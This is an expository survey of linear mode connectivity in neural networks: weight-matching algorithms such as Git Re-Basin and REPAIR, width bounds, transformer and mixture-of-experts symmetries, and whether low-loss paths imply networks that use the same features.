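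If the loss is convex in the output and has a slope of at most 1, the barrier above the interpolated loss is at most $4\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon/\delta^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $k$ is the number of outputs. With ten outputs and 95% confidence, the bound is about $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so a useful guarantee requires a very small $\varepsilon$ and even wider layers.

With one hidden layer, the result improves on the theorem of Entezari and colleagues. The required width grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-(2d+4)}$, so with ten inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many neurons instead of 17 million times as many. The result also extends to other distributions without heavy tails, such as the uniform distribution.

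The lower bound on matching shows that any approach requiring a close match between neurons in every layer has this exponential dependence. Ferbach and colleagues acknowledge that, at ordinary widths, experiments find a barrier between matched networks before training. The barrier disappears only after enough training steps, so a useful theory has to explain how training changes the weights. The theorem instead assumes that the neurons in each layer are independent, which nobody has proved for deep networks after training.

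### Neurons near a low-dimensional set

The proposed solution is that training concentrates the neurons' incoming weights near a low-dimensional set. A neuron may have 100 incoming weights, but if training uses only ten combinations of them, matching neurons is a ten-dimensional problem. Halving the mismatch bound then takes 32 times as many neurons, rather than $10^{15}$ times as many.

Training does this on a small scale in the linear network with one input. It stretches the neuron distribution in the direction $a_i+w_i$ and shrinks it in the direction $a_i-w_i$. Ferbach and colleagues measure the approximate dimension of a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by

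$$\mathrm{Dim}(\Sigma)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals $n$ when the variance is the same in all $n$ directions, and 1 when it all lies in one direction. In the linear network, it falls from 2 before training to 1.33 afterwards.

Their Theorem 5.4 assumes that most of the variance of a layer's weights lies in $k$ directions, and replaces the number of dimensions in the exponent with $k$. This faster rate holds only while the distance between matched neurons is larger than the spread of the weights in the remaining directions. If $k=10$ and that spread is 40% of the spread in the main directions, the faster rate holds up to $10^{10}$ neurons.

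This alone doesn't remove the tower of exponentials, because the theorem takes $k$ to be a fixed fraction of the minimum width of the layer below. Ferbach and colleagues describe how to remove it by also assuming that the mismatch in one layer doesn't fall mainly in the directions that the next layer amplifies. The required width of each layer would then depend only on its own $k$. They argue that this assumption is plausible because signals don't grow without limit in real networks, but they don't prove that training produces weights that satisfy it.

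They tested the link between dimension and barriers with networks that had three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They trained these on MNIST with SGD, using learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and four runs, and matched the neurons in three ways:

- **Plain weight matching** minimises the squared distance between partners' incoming weights.
- **Weighted matching**, their new method, minimises the squared difference between partners' weighted sums on real data. It ignores differences in directions that the data hardly use.
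- **Activation matching** minimises the squared difference between partners' outputs on the training examples.

The barrier tended to be larger when the corresponding matrix had a higher approximate dimension. This trend was less clear at a learning rate of 0.1, but still visible. Weighted matching consistently beat plain weight matching.

This supports the explanation only indirectly. Changing the learning rate also changes how far the weights move and how well the network fits, and either could affect the barrier independently of dimension. The experiment kept the width at 512, so it didn't test whether the barrier falls with width at the rate expected from the dimension. Results with Adam were less clear, and Ferbach and colleagues left them out. They suggest that the optimiser may affect whether weights remain independent during training, which would undermine the central assumption of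 their theorems.

*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies an extreme case of concentration. A teacher network with $M$ ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, labels inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. A student network with $m$ neurons learns to reproduce the labels, and all outgoing weights stay fixed at 1. In every zero-loss solution, each student neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of one teacher neuron, and the multiples for each teacher neuron add up to 1, so the student neurons lie on $M$ rays however many inputs there are.

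If two solutions have neurons on the same rays in the same positions, every point on the straight line between them also has zero loss. A barrier after matching comes only from differences in how many neurons each solution has on each ray. Zhan and colleagues assume that one student neuron is reserved for each ray and that every other neuron is equally likely to lie on any ray. With $M=6$ rays, about 24% of the neurons lack a partner when the student has $m=12$ neurons, but only about 5% when $m=600$. The unmatched neurons also become smaller as more neurons share each ray. With a further simplifying assumption about the matched neurons, they show that the barrier above the interpolated loss falls at least as fast as $m^{-1/2}$, whatever the input dimension.

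A perfect match always exists at $m=M$. As width increases, the barrier rises to a peak near $m=2M$ and then falls. Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern in solutions that SGD reached with 7 to 36 neurons, for $M=6$ and eight inputs. In four-layer networks on MNIST with widths from 15 to 100, the barrier after matching also rose and then fell.

The result covers only zero-loss solutions, but in Safran and Shamir's experiments, students with no extra neurons often ended at bad local minima. In simulations, Zhan and colleagues found that the assumption about rays holds at small learning rates. At large rates, some student neurons end up at zero, which helps the matching because two zero neurons match perfectly.

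### Why a straight line needs more neurons than a curve

For networks with one hidden layer, the width term in Shevchenko and Mondelli's bound for curved paths doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The general bounds for straight lines instead shrink like a power of $m$ whose exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension.

The curved path keeps neurons from both networks side by side, so it only requires half of each network to give nearly the same output as the whole. The straight path averages pairs of neurons, so every neuron needs a close match in the other network.

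Suppose each neuron's incoming weights form a random direction in 100 dimensions. Even the best match among 10,000 candidate partners typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Averaging the two neurons' weights gives a direction about 33 degrees from each, so the network at the midpoint consists of neurons that neither original network had. By contrast, removing half of 10,000 such neurons changes the output by only about 0.01 if their contributions have variance 1.

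The straight-line result also requires the training runs to be more similar. Theorem 3.1 of Ferbach and colleagues requires both networks to have the same training time and starting distribution, so that they end with samples from one distribution. Shevchenko and Mondelli's theorem allows the training times and starting distributions to differ.

Ferbach and colleagues suggest that the two requirements may be closer than this. They bound the change in output from dropping half the neurons by the Wasserstein distance between the two halves, which is of order $m^{-1/d}$. They therefore argue that networks become dropout stable at the same rate as they become linearly connected, but note that nobody has shown the bound to be tight.

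The bound can't be tight for independent neurons in more than two dimensions. With 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, $m^{-1/d}$ is 0.91, while the actual change is about 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is much larger because it is the largest difference between the two halves' averages of any function with slope at most 1, and that function can be chosen to separate those particular samples. The network's output on a given input is the average of a single function, fixed before the neurons are drawn.

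## Experiments on straight paths between trained networks

The general bounds for straight paths require far more neurons than anyone can train, so only experiments can show whether matching works at practical widths. The simplest experiments join two networks that share the early part of their training, without any matching.

### Networks that share the start of training

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own SGD noise. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two trained networks, without reordering any neurons.

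With $k=0$, the copies share only their random starting weights. The error on the line between them rose by less than one percentage point for LeNet, but to the level of random guessing for every larger network, so an identical start is not enough to prevent a barrier. The table shows how much training the copies had to share before the barrier in test error disappeared.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
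|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 lasted somewhat longer, and the one for Inception-v3 remained at every $k$ tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the trend by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run whatever the value of $k$, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers hardly changed, so the trend depends on the state of the network when the copies separate.

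The same test helped explain when heavily pruned networks train well. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at step $k$ and trained again. The sparsest of these networks reached full accuracy only when two copies trained with different SGD noise had no barrier between them. With $k=0$, a ResNet-20 with 17% of its weights remaining had a barrier and lost 3.2 points of accuracy. Resetting the weights to a slightly later step removed both the barrier and the accuracy loss.

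In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) made a preliminary comparison of such sibling networks with independently trained ones. They copied partly trained MNIST networks, along with the optimiser state, and trained the copies to epoch 500 with different data orders. They counted a pair as connected if the loss on the line between the two networks rose above the loss interpolated from its ends by less than ten times the average loss at the ends. Most of the 31 sibling pairs had low barriers, while independent pairs had much larger ones. The paper's formula for the line has no reordering step.

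The siblings also resembled each other internally. Along the line between two siblings, most neurons were active on the same images as at the end of the line, a far larger share than between independent networks. In convolutional networks, siblings that separated at epoch 50 shared 60% of the weight directions that leave the outputs unchanged, and those that separated at epoch 250 shared about 75%. These results fit the idea that shared training gives each neuron a role that it later keeps. Independent networks have no shared training, so a matching algorithm has to work out which neurons correspond.

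### Git Re-Basin

In 2022, simulated annealing was the main way to search for a neuron order with a low barrier, but it was slow and not very effective. *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, introduced three algorithms to replace it that were faster or more effective.

**Activation matching**, which pairs neurons by their outputs on the training examples, treats each layer as a separate assignment problem.

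**Weight matching** uses no data. It looks for the order that brings the two complete weight vectors closest together. In a deep network this is much harder than matching a single layer, because the best order for one layer depends on the orders of the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with more than two layers of weights, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. Their approximation fixes every order except that of one layer $\ell$, and chooses the permutation matrix $P_\ell$ that maximises

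$$\Big\langle P_\ell,\;W_\ell^AP_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B\Big\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The first term scores how well each pair of neurons agrees in incoming weights, and the second does the same for outgoing weights. This is again an assignment problem. The algorithm visits the layers in random order and repeats until no layer changes, usually within seconds or minutes.

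**Straight-through matching** tries to minimise the loss halfway between network A and a reordered network B. Ordinary gradient descent can't search over neuron orders, because a small change to the weights can't turn one order into another. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate set of freely adjustable weights. At each step it finds the reordering of network B closest to these weights, computes the loss at the midpoint between that reordering and network A, and uses the gradient to update the adjustable weights. This method gave the lowest barriers but took much more computation.

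All three algorithms removed the barrier between MNIST networks. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. On CIFAR-10, standard VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks kept a barrier after weight matching. The barrier shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the layers, and it reached zero for wide ResNet-20 networks, the first such result for independently trained ResNets.

According to Ito and colleagues, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its standard width, and VGG-16 had to be 4 times its standard width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so ResNet-20 goes from about 270,000 weights to about 280 million, for a dataset with 50,000 training images.

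In fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier at the start of training, but it faded gradually as training went on. Benzing and colleagues got a lower barrier at the start by using the neuron order found at the end of training, which suggests that part of the early barrier came from the search failing to find a good order. Before training, the weights are random and give a matching algorithm little information, even if a good order exists.

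The algorithms also connected networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one ResNet-20 trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and another trained on the reverse. After weight matching, a network on the straight path between the two had lower test loss than either, but not higher accuracy. Averaging the two networks' outputs worked better still, but takes twice the memory and computation of a single network.

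### Why averaging weakens the signal

A good order can still leave a barrier, because matched neurons are similar but not identical. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer and its partner in the other network. Suppose that, over the training inputs, their weighted sums have mean zero, the same variance $v$, and correlation $\rho$. Averaging the neurons' weights also averages their weighted sums, so the variance at the midpoint is

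$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,v.$$

Averaging two paired neurons keeps all of their variance if they are identical, 80% if their correlation is 0.6, and half if they are uncorrelated. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it further. If each of 20 layers reduced the standard deviation by only 5%, the final signal's standard deviation would be 36% of its original value.

In *REPAIR* (2022), Jordan and colleagues identified this shrinkage as a cause of the barriers left after matching. To correct it, they measure the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's weighted sum in both end networks, then shift and rescale the averaged network's weighted sums so that their means and standard deviations lie midway between those of the two ends. In a network with batch normalisation, recomputing the stored means and variances has this effect.

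According to *BUMP*, the results of *Git Re-Basin* held only for very wide networks with layer normalisation. This standardises the outputs of a layer separately for each input, which automatically undoes any uniform shrinkage. With the correction, Jordan and colleagues extended the results to networks with batch normalisation and to networks with no normalisation.

In a network without normalisation layers, however, the corrected midpoint no longer lies on the straight line, because rescaling a neuron changes its weights. The correction is zero at both ends and changes gradually between them, so the corrected networks form a curved path. Low loss along this path is evidence of mode connectivity after matching, but not strictly of linear mode connectivity.

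### Small gains near the ends

Accuracy can peak between each end of the line and the midpoint, rather than falling steadily. In *BUMP* (2026), Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs, and matched the neurons within each pair. The peaks are near the two ends, about a tenth of the way along the line in the widest networks, although the name stands for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". The table gives the average change in test accuracy at positions chosen using the training images.

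| Width | After matching | Without matching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times standard | +0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| 8 times standard | +0.12 points | −0.04 points |
| 16 times standard | +0.18 points | −0.07 points |

The gains were small but consistent. They were negligible at the standard width and at twice that width, and the barriers remained large even after matching. The gains were often larger partway through training. When Kiss and colleagues removed 95% of the weights, the gain rose to about 1.5 points and the networks' accuracy fell to about 75%.

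Kiss and colleagues also tested whether any small change to the weights would help. They moved each network towards a random point as far away as its matched partner and found no gain at the fixed positions. They then reversed about half of the individual weight changes, which keeps the distance the same but destroys the pattern, and accuracy fell slightly. The improvement therefore depends on moving towards another trained network whose neurons line up.

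In the networks of 16 times the standard width, moving the full distance in a random direction changed accuracy only slightly. Even a lot of random noise has little effect on a wide network, because the noise is spread over many weights and largely averages out. Low error along a line between two very wide networks is therefore less remarkable than the same result at the standard width, although the direction to another solution is not random.

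### Very wide networks without matching

When Ito and colleagues averaged networks without matching their neurons, the averaged networks at 16 or 32 times the standard width were almost as accurate as the originals. Accuracy held up this well even though averaging unrelated neurons halves their variance, which is the shrinkage that *REPAIR* corrects. This is possible because the signal shrinks without becoming scrambled.

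Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the two networks' weights in one layer, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ the signals that enter it. If the signal reaching this layer at the midpoint is the average of $z_A$ and $z_B$, the layer computes

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}=\frac{W_Az_A+W_Bz_B+W_Az_B+W_Bz_A}{4}.$$

If matching has made the networks nearly identical, all four terms are nearly equal, and their average is the original signal. In very wide, unmatched networks, Ito and colleagues found that each network's weights hardly responded to the other's signals, so the mixed terms $W_Az_B$ and $W_Bz_A$ were small. The midpoint therefore keeps both original signals, at reduced strength.

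The signal must also pass through the activation function. ReLU applied to a sum usually differs from the sum of the separate ReLUs, but the two are equal if the networks use different neurons. Ito and colleagues found that most neurons in their wide networks received almost no signal, and that the strongly active neurons of two networks overlapped less as width grew. One large network can then contain two small working networks that use separate neurons, much like the two half-size networks in the path of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

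The reduced strength affects the loss more than the accuracy. For the fully connected networks, which have four layers of weights, Ito and colleagues' formula predicts that the class scores at the midpoint are one eighth of the two networks' average scores. Suppose both networks score the correct class 10 points above nine equally scored alternatives. Their loss is then 0.0004. At the midpoint the lead is 1.25 points, so the network still gives the right answer, but with a probability of only 28% and a loss of 1.27. Multiplying the scores by 8 restores the original loss. Ito and colleagues estimated the best multiplier from a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest.

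The table shows the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, with and without weight matching. Each entry is the average over three pairs of networks, with its standard deviation. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Network and dataset | Width | Drop without matching | Drop after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 points | 0.0 ± 0.1 points |
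| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 points | 4.9 ± 4.4 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 points | 7.0 ± 3.7 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 points | 5.1 ± 2.9 points |

Matching helped only on MNIST. The other rows show that it was unnecessary in these networks, but with three pairs and such large variations, they don't show that it is harmful. Random reordering didn't hurt the averages much either.

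These results depend on strong weight decay. When Ito and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, more neurons carried a signal, the two networks interfered with each other, and large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

Ito and colleagues also point out that the two explanations are incompatible. Matching works by making the networks' weights similar, whereas averaging without matching works when the weights are nearly at right angles. A low barrier at a very large width therefore doesn't by itself show that the networks contain the same neurons in a different order.

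### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Reordering neurons is not the only change that leaves a transformer's function the same. In an attention layer, the network multiplies each word's representation by a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$, and the dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much the first word draws on the second. For representations $x$ and $y$, this is

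$$(Qx)\cdot(Ky)=x^\top Q^\top K\,y.$$

Replacing $Q$ by $MQ$ and $K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top K$ leaves the product $Q^\top K$ unchanged for every invertible matrix $M$, including but not limited to permutation matrices. For example, $M$ can reverse every sign, which no reordering can undo. The old and new layers then compute the same function, but at the midpoint between them all queries and keys are zero, so the layer gives every word equal weight.

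*BUMP* credits Theus and colleagues (2025) with finding the first straight low-loss paths between transformers, by matching over a broader class of symmetries. But such matching still left a clear barrier on the straight line between the small GPT-2 models of Zhang and colleagues.

Mixture-of-experts models have further symmetries. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that gives each expert a score for every input. The model combines the experts' outputs using weights computed from these scores. A sparse model uses only the few experts with the highest scores. Reordering the experts along with their scores doesn't change the model's output, and neither does adding the same amount to every score.

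In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only symmetries of the gate, under conditions that rule out special cases such as duplicate experts. The experts also have their own neuron symmetries.

Only the order of the experts matters for a straight path. If the gate of model B adds a common amount $c(x)$ to all its scores, then a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, every score contains the same extra amount $t\,c(x)$, which doesn't affect the output. Tran and colleagues therefore matched the experts without correcting the shift. After matching, they found straight low-loss paths for models that use all experts, models that use only a few at a time, and models with an expert shared by all inputs.

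### Giving neurons fixed roles

If barriers arise because neurons take on roles in a different order in each network, networks whose neurons have fixed roles should not need matching. Researchers have tested this by making the neurons in a layer unequal before training, so that swapping two of them changes the function. For example, they have removed different connections from each neuron or fixed some of its weights at random values. Some of these networks are connected by straight low-loss paths without matching, but others are not.

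Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain the difference by what the neurons can do on real data. Inputs are often strongly correlated, so a neuron that lacks one connection may recover the missing information from another. Two neurons may then be interchangeable on the data even though their connections differ. They can still differ in the smallest weights with which they can perform each role, which Bürgin and colleagues call the role's cost.

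A small example, based on one of theirs, has four inputs, $a$, $0.1a$, $b$ and $0.1b$. Neuron 1 receives only $a$ and $0.1b$, and neuron 2 receives only $0.1a$ and $b$, so either neuron can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. If neuron 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, each needs a weight of 1, and the squared weights sum to 2. If they swap functions, each needs a weight of 10, and the squared weights sum to 200. Training that favours small weights will therefore tend to produce the first arrangement in every run.

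If the weak inputs were as strong as the others, both assignments would have a penalty of 2. The two neurons would still have different connections, but nothing would lead separate runs to the same assignment, and the barrier would return. A straight path without matching therefore requires roles whose penalty, on the network's input data, is clearly lower for some neurons than for others. Bürgin and colleagues prove these results for inputs confined to a subspace, one layer at a time.

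### More than two solutions

A low-loss path between two networks doesn't show whether a whole collection of solutions forms one simple region. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, propose that many solutions form a star, with a straight low-loss line joining each one to a common centre. Any two of these solutions are then connected by a low-loss path that bends once, at the centre, even if the straight line between them has a barrier.

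They prove this for the setting that Zhan and colleagues also use, where each of the student's $m$ neurons either is zero or lies on the ray of one of the $M$ teacher neurons. The straight line between two solutions has zero loss exactly when, at every position, the two solutions' neurons lie on the same ray or at least one of them is zero.

This suggests building a centre by putting a copy of each teacher neuron at a position where all the solutions have a student neuron on that teacher neuron's ray, and setting all the other neurons to zero. The lines from this centre to the solutions satisfy the condition, so they have zero loss.

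Without matching, such positions are rare. If neurons fall on the rays at random, $k$ solutions agree on a particular ray at a given position with a probability of $M^{-k}$. Lin and colleagues prove that a centre exists for $k$ random solutions with probability at least

$$1-M\Big(1-\frac1{M^k}\Big)^{m-kM}.$$

With $M=4$, a 99% guarantee requires about 100 neurons for two solutions, 6,150 for five and 6.3 million for ten. With matching, the required number of neurons no longer grows with the number of solutions. Every solution has at least one neuron on each ray, so reordering can put one neuron from each ray at the same $M$ positions in every solution. One centre then works for any number of solutions, even when $m=M$.

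Lin and colleagues also compared the length of the shortest zero-loss path with the straight-line distance. For solutions found by SGD, the ratio fell towards 1 as the student got wider. They attribute this to SGD leaving most student neurons close to zero. If a share $r$ of the neurons is exactly zero, a path with one bend is at most $1+C/(r\sqrt m)$ times as long as the straight line, where $C$ is a constant. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also gave evidence for the star shape and the short paths.

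A star is weaker than the strong form of the permutation conjecture, which requires straight low-loss lines between every pair of solutions after one reordering of each solution's neurons. Matching networks in pairs can't establish that form, because the matches may be inconsistent. For example, neuron 1 of network A may match neuron 2 of B, which matches neuron 3 of C, which matches neuron 4 of A.

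The algorithm C²M³, which Crisostomi describes, rules out such contradictions by matching every network to a shared order instead of to another network. Let $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ be the permutations that take each network to the shared order. The match from A to B is then $P_B^{-1}P_A$, and going from A to B to C and back gives

$$(P_A^{-1}P_C)(P_C^{-1}P_B)(P_B^{-1}P_A)=I,$$

so each neuron returns to where it started. No network serves as the reference, which makes it possible to average several networks without favouring one. An accurate average is still weaker evidence than the strong conjecture needs, because the lines between individual networks could have barriers elsewhere.

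### Where matching works, and what a failure means

The conjecture is best supported for image classifiers that are much wider than usual and fully trained on simple data. It holds for fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, and for ResNet-20 at 32 times its standard width on CIFAR-10. At standard widths, the ResNets and VGG networks tested on CIFAR-10 still have a clear loss barrier between solutions, as do the networks tested on ImageNet. The evidence for transformers is mixed, and the positive results depend on more than reordering neurons.

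Training settings can also determine whether a low-loss straight path is found. Ainsworth and colleagues report that they failed to find one on MNIST between VGG networks, and between fully connected networks trained with too low a learning rate under SGD or too high a learning rate under Adam. They also failed with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network in which many filters read only one channel each. Reordering the channels that enter a layer of these filters forces the same order on the channels that leave it, so there are fewer orders to choose from.

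Most of these failures don't prove that a barrier exists under every order. The neurons in a fully connected network with three layers of 512 neurons can be ordered in about $10^{3498}$ ways, and those in VGG-16 in about $10^{35160}$. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for realistic widths. Several failures are known to come at least partly from the method. Simulated annealing could not match a VGG-16 network even to a reordered copy of itself, for which a perfect order exists. Straight-through matching found lower barriers than weight matching between the same networks, and *REPAIR* lowered barriers without changing the order.

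Some barriers are real, though. Suppose a teacher has two neurons and a student has three. One solution has two neurons on the first ray and one on the second, and another solution has one on the first and two on the second. Every order pairs at least two neurons from different rays, so by the condition of Lin and colleagues, no reordering gives a straight line with zero loss. If neurons on the same ray share it equally, the best-matched midpoint computes

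$$\tfrac34\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\tfrac34\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\tfrac14\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, it outputs 0.75 instead of 1. No matching algorithm could make the two networks linearly connected, even though Lin and colleagues prove that a zero-loss path with at most four straight segments joins any two solutions at this width.

Barriers in standard-width ResNets could come from the same mismatch in the number of neurons per role, or from a search that misses a better ordering of the neurons. Experiments haven't separated the two explanations. If a better algorithm removed the barrier, that would show the search was at fault for the networks tested, but continued failure wouldn't show that no better ordering exists. There is also no theoretical lower bound on the barrier that holds for every ordering of the neurons in trained deep networks.

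## What a low-loss path does and does not show

A low-loss path between two networks shows that the loss on one dataset stays low along that path. It does not show that the networks make their predictions in the same way or that training could move one network along the path to the other, though people often conclude both.

### Same loss, different behaviour

The networks along a path can all have low training loss even if some of them have high loss on new data or give different outputs from one another. If they all give the same output as each other for any given input, both losses are constant along the path, so they are low throughout if they are low at the ends.

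Two models can be connected by a path of zero training loss and still rely on different features. Consider a linear model that computes $w_1s+w_2b$, where $s$ describes the shape of an object, $b$ describes the background, and the correct answer is $s$. If $b=s$ in every training image, any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit the training data perfectly, so the straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ has zero training loss. The model at $(1,0)$ uses only the shape, while the model at $(0,1)$ uses only the background.

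On new images where $s$ and $b$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the model a fraction $t$ of the way along the path has error $t(b-s)$. Its average squared loss is $2t^2$, which rises from 0 to 2 along the path. Testing on ordinary images, where $b$ still equals $s$, would not reveal this rise.

Most studies of connectivity measure the training loss, and some also use ordinary test data, with mixed results. Mean-field theorems bound the expected loss on new data from the training distribution. Swapping two neurons through an idle third neuron leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, but it only connects reordered copies of the same network.

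### Networks that use different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether low-loss paths join networks that use different features of an image. They treat each image as the product of independent factors, such as the object's shape and the background. A network is invariant to factor $i$ if changing it at random doesn't raise the loss:

$$L(\theta;\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta;\mathcal D_{i\to\alpha})\big],$$

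where $\mathcal D_{i\to\alpha}$ is the dataset with factor $i$ set to $\alpha$ in every image. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. The two ends of the linear example are dissimilar, because one is invariant to the background and the other to the shape. Despite its name, the definition only compares responses to altered inputs, so two networks with different internal computations can count as similar.

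Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard images to control which features a network learned. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together identified the class. In a third dataset, they attached a picture of clothing to each CIFAR-10 image, with one kind of clothing for each class. Networks tend to learn such simple cues rather than the objects. They tested the networks on images with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the original cue on a random image.

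They then trained some ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the box and others on images without it. The second kind ignores the box, so it also performs well on images that have one. Along quadratic Bezier curves between the two kinds of network, accuracy stayed high on the type of data used to find the curve, but not on the altered images. Straight paths between them didn't maintain high accuracy, even after activation matching.

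That failure is weak evidence about cues, because independently trained ResNets of standard width usually have a barrier between them after matching, even when they learn from the same images. The curves are more informative because they show that a low-loss path can join networks that respond differently to altered images.

### The dispute over the proof

Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that, with enough overparameterisation, a low-loss path joins any two mechanistically dissimilar solutions. The proof relies on a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues. Under that theorem, a zero-loss path joins any two minima if two conditions hold. First, every layer must have at least one more neuron than zero loss requires. Second, the smallest network with zero loss must have only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. Lubana and colleagues leave out the second condition when they restate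 the theorem.

This assumption excludes the networks that the proof covers. Şimşek and colleagues describe all the zero-loss solutions of a wider network. Each consists of copies of the smallest network's neurons, plus neurons whose contributions cancel. These solutions all compute the same function, so they can't use different cues.

That description also requires a single hidden layer and data that covers the whole input space. A network with zero loss on such data gives the right answer for every possible image, including those with the box in the wrong place. For deeper networks, Şimşek and colleagues prove that the solutions built from the smallest network are connected, but they don't prove that these are the only minima.

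According to Lubana and colleagues, the theorem's proof does not use the data distribution. The counterexample by Kuditipudi and colleagues shows why the distribution matters. Its two disconnected networks use different input coordinates, and both fit the data only because the dataset covers so few of the possible inputs. Şimşek and colleagues contrast this example with their setting of infinite data.

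The claim does hold for some much wider networks. Lubana and colleagues also cite *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), whose theorems don't assume a unique solution and so cover networks that use different cues. They describe its condition as layers that never get wider towards the output, but for networks of modest width, the theorem also requires linearly independent training inputs. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet that requirement, because its images have 3,072 input values each, so at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images can be linearly independent. For arbitrary data, the paper requires a width of 100,000 neurons for CIFAR-10, or about half that under Nguyen's later theorem. Even so, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes the 2019 result as requiring only "mild overparameterization".

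The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks in the experiments. Dropout stability offers a more practical argument, because its path doesn't depend on what the neurons detect. If one solution uses the box and the other uses the object, the path gradually switches from the first network's output to the second's. The two outputs agree on the training images, so the loss stays low. They disagree on images with the box in the wrong place, so the prediction for those images changes along the path.

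### What a straight line adds

Low-loss curved paths can join networks that behave differently, so a straight line might be a better test of similarity. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line joins them, even after reordering neurons.

Their theorem goes in the opposite direction, from a difference in features to the lack of a path. It applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and equal, fixed outgoing weights. If two such networks use features of different complexity, no reordering of their neurons makes the loss zero all along the straight line between them. A feature's complexity here depends on how many thresholds are needed to read the class from it.

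On a given training example, each neuron's weighted sum changes linearly along the line, so its output, plotted against $t$, is either straight or bends upwards where the neuron switches on or off. Zero loss requires the outputs to add up to a constant. Upward bends can't cancel, so no neuron can switch partway along. Matched neurons must therefore be active on the same examples, except where a neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero at one end. Lubana and colleagues argue that neurons reading a one-threshold feature and those reading a many-threshold feature can't meet this condition.

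The conjecture fails in small networks of this kind. The two three-neuron students that split a two-neuron teacher's rays differently compute the same function on every input, so they share every invariance. Yet the straight line between them has a loss barrier however their neurons are ordered. The reverse inference also fails, since in the linear model a zero-loss line joins a model that uses shape to one that uses the background.

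A barrier may still be a useful sign when two networks share part of their training. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with the box, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, a low-loss straight line still joined the new network to the old one, and the new network still relied on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that did not rely on the box. If the box had predicted the class in every original training image, the original network had learned nothing reusable about the objects, and a barrier appeared even at small learning rates.

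They also tried to change a network's behaviour by deliberately creating a barrier. Their method adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss. A barrier term pushes the loss towards 1 at random points on the line between the old network and the one being fine-tuned. For each class, a representation term reduces the difference between the network's average internal responses with and without the cue.

The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The box was in 60% of the original training images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without it. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box scores about 10%.

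| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in random place | Original box, random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Representation term only | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
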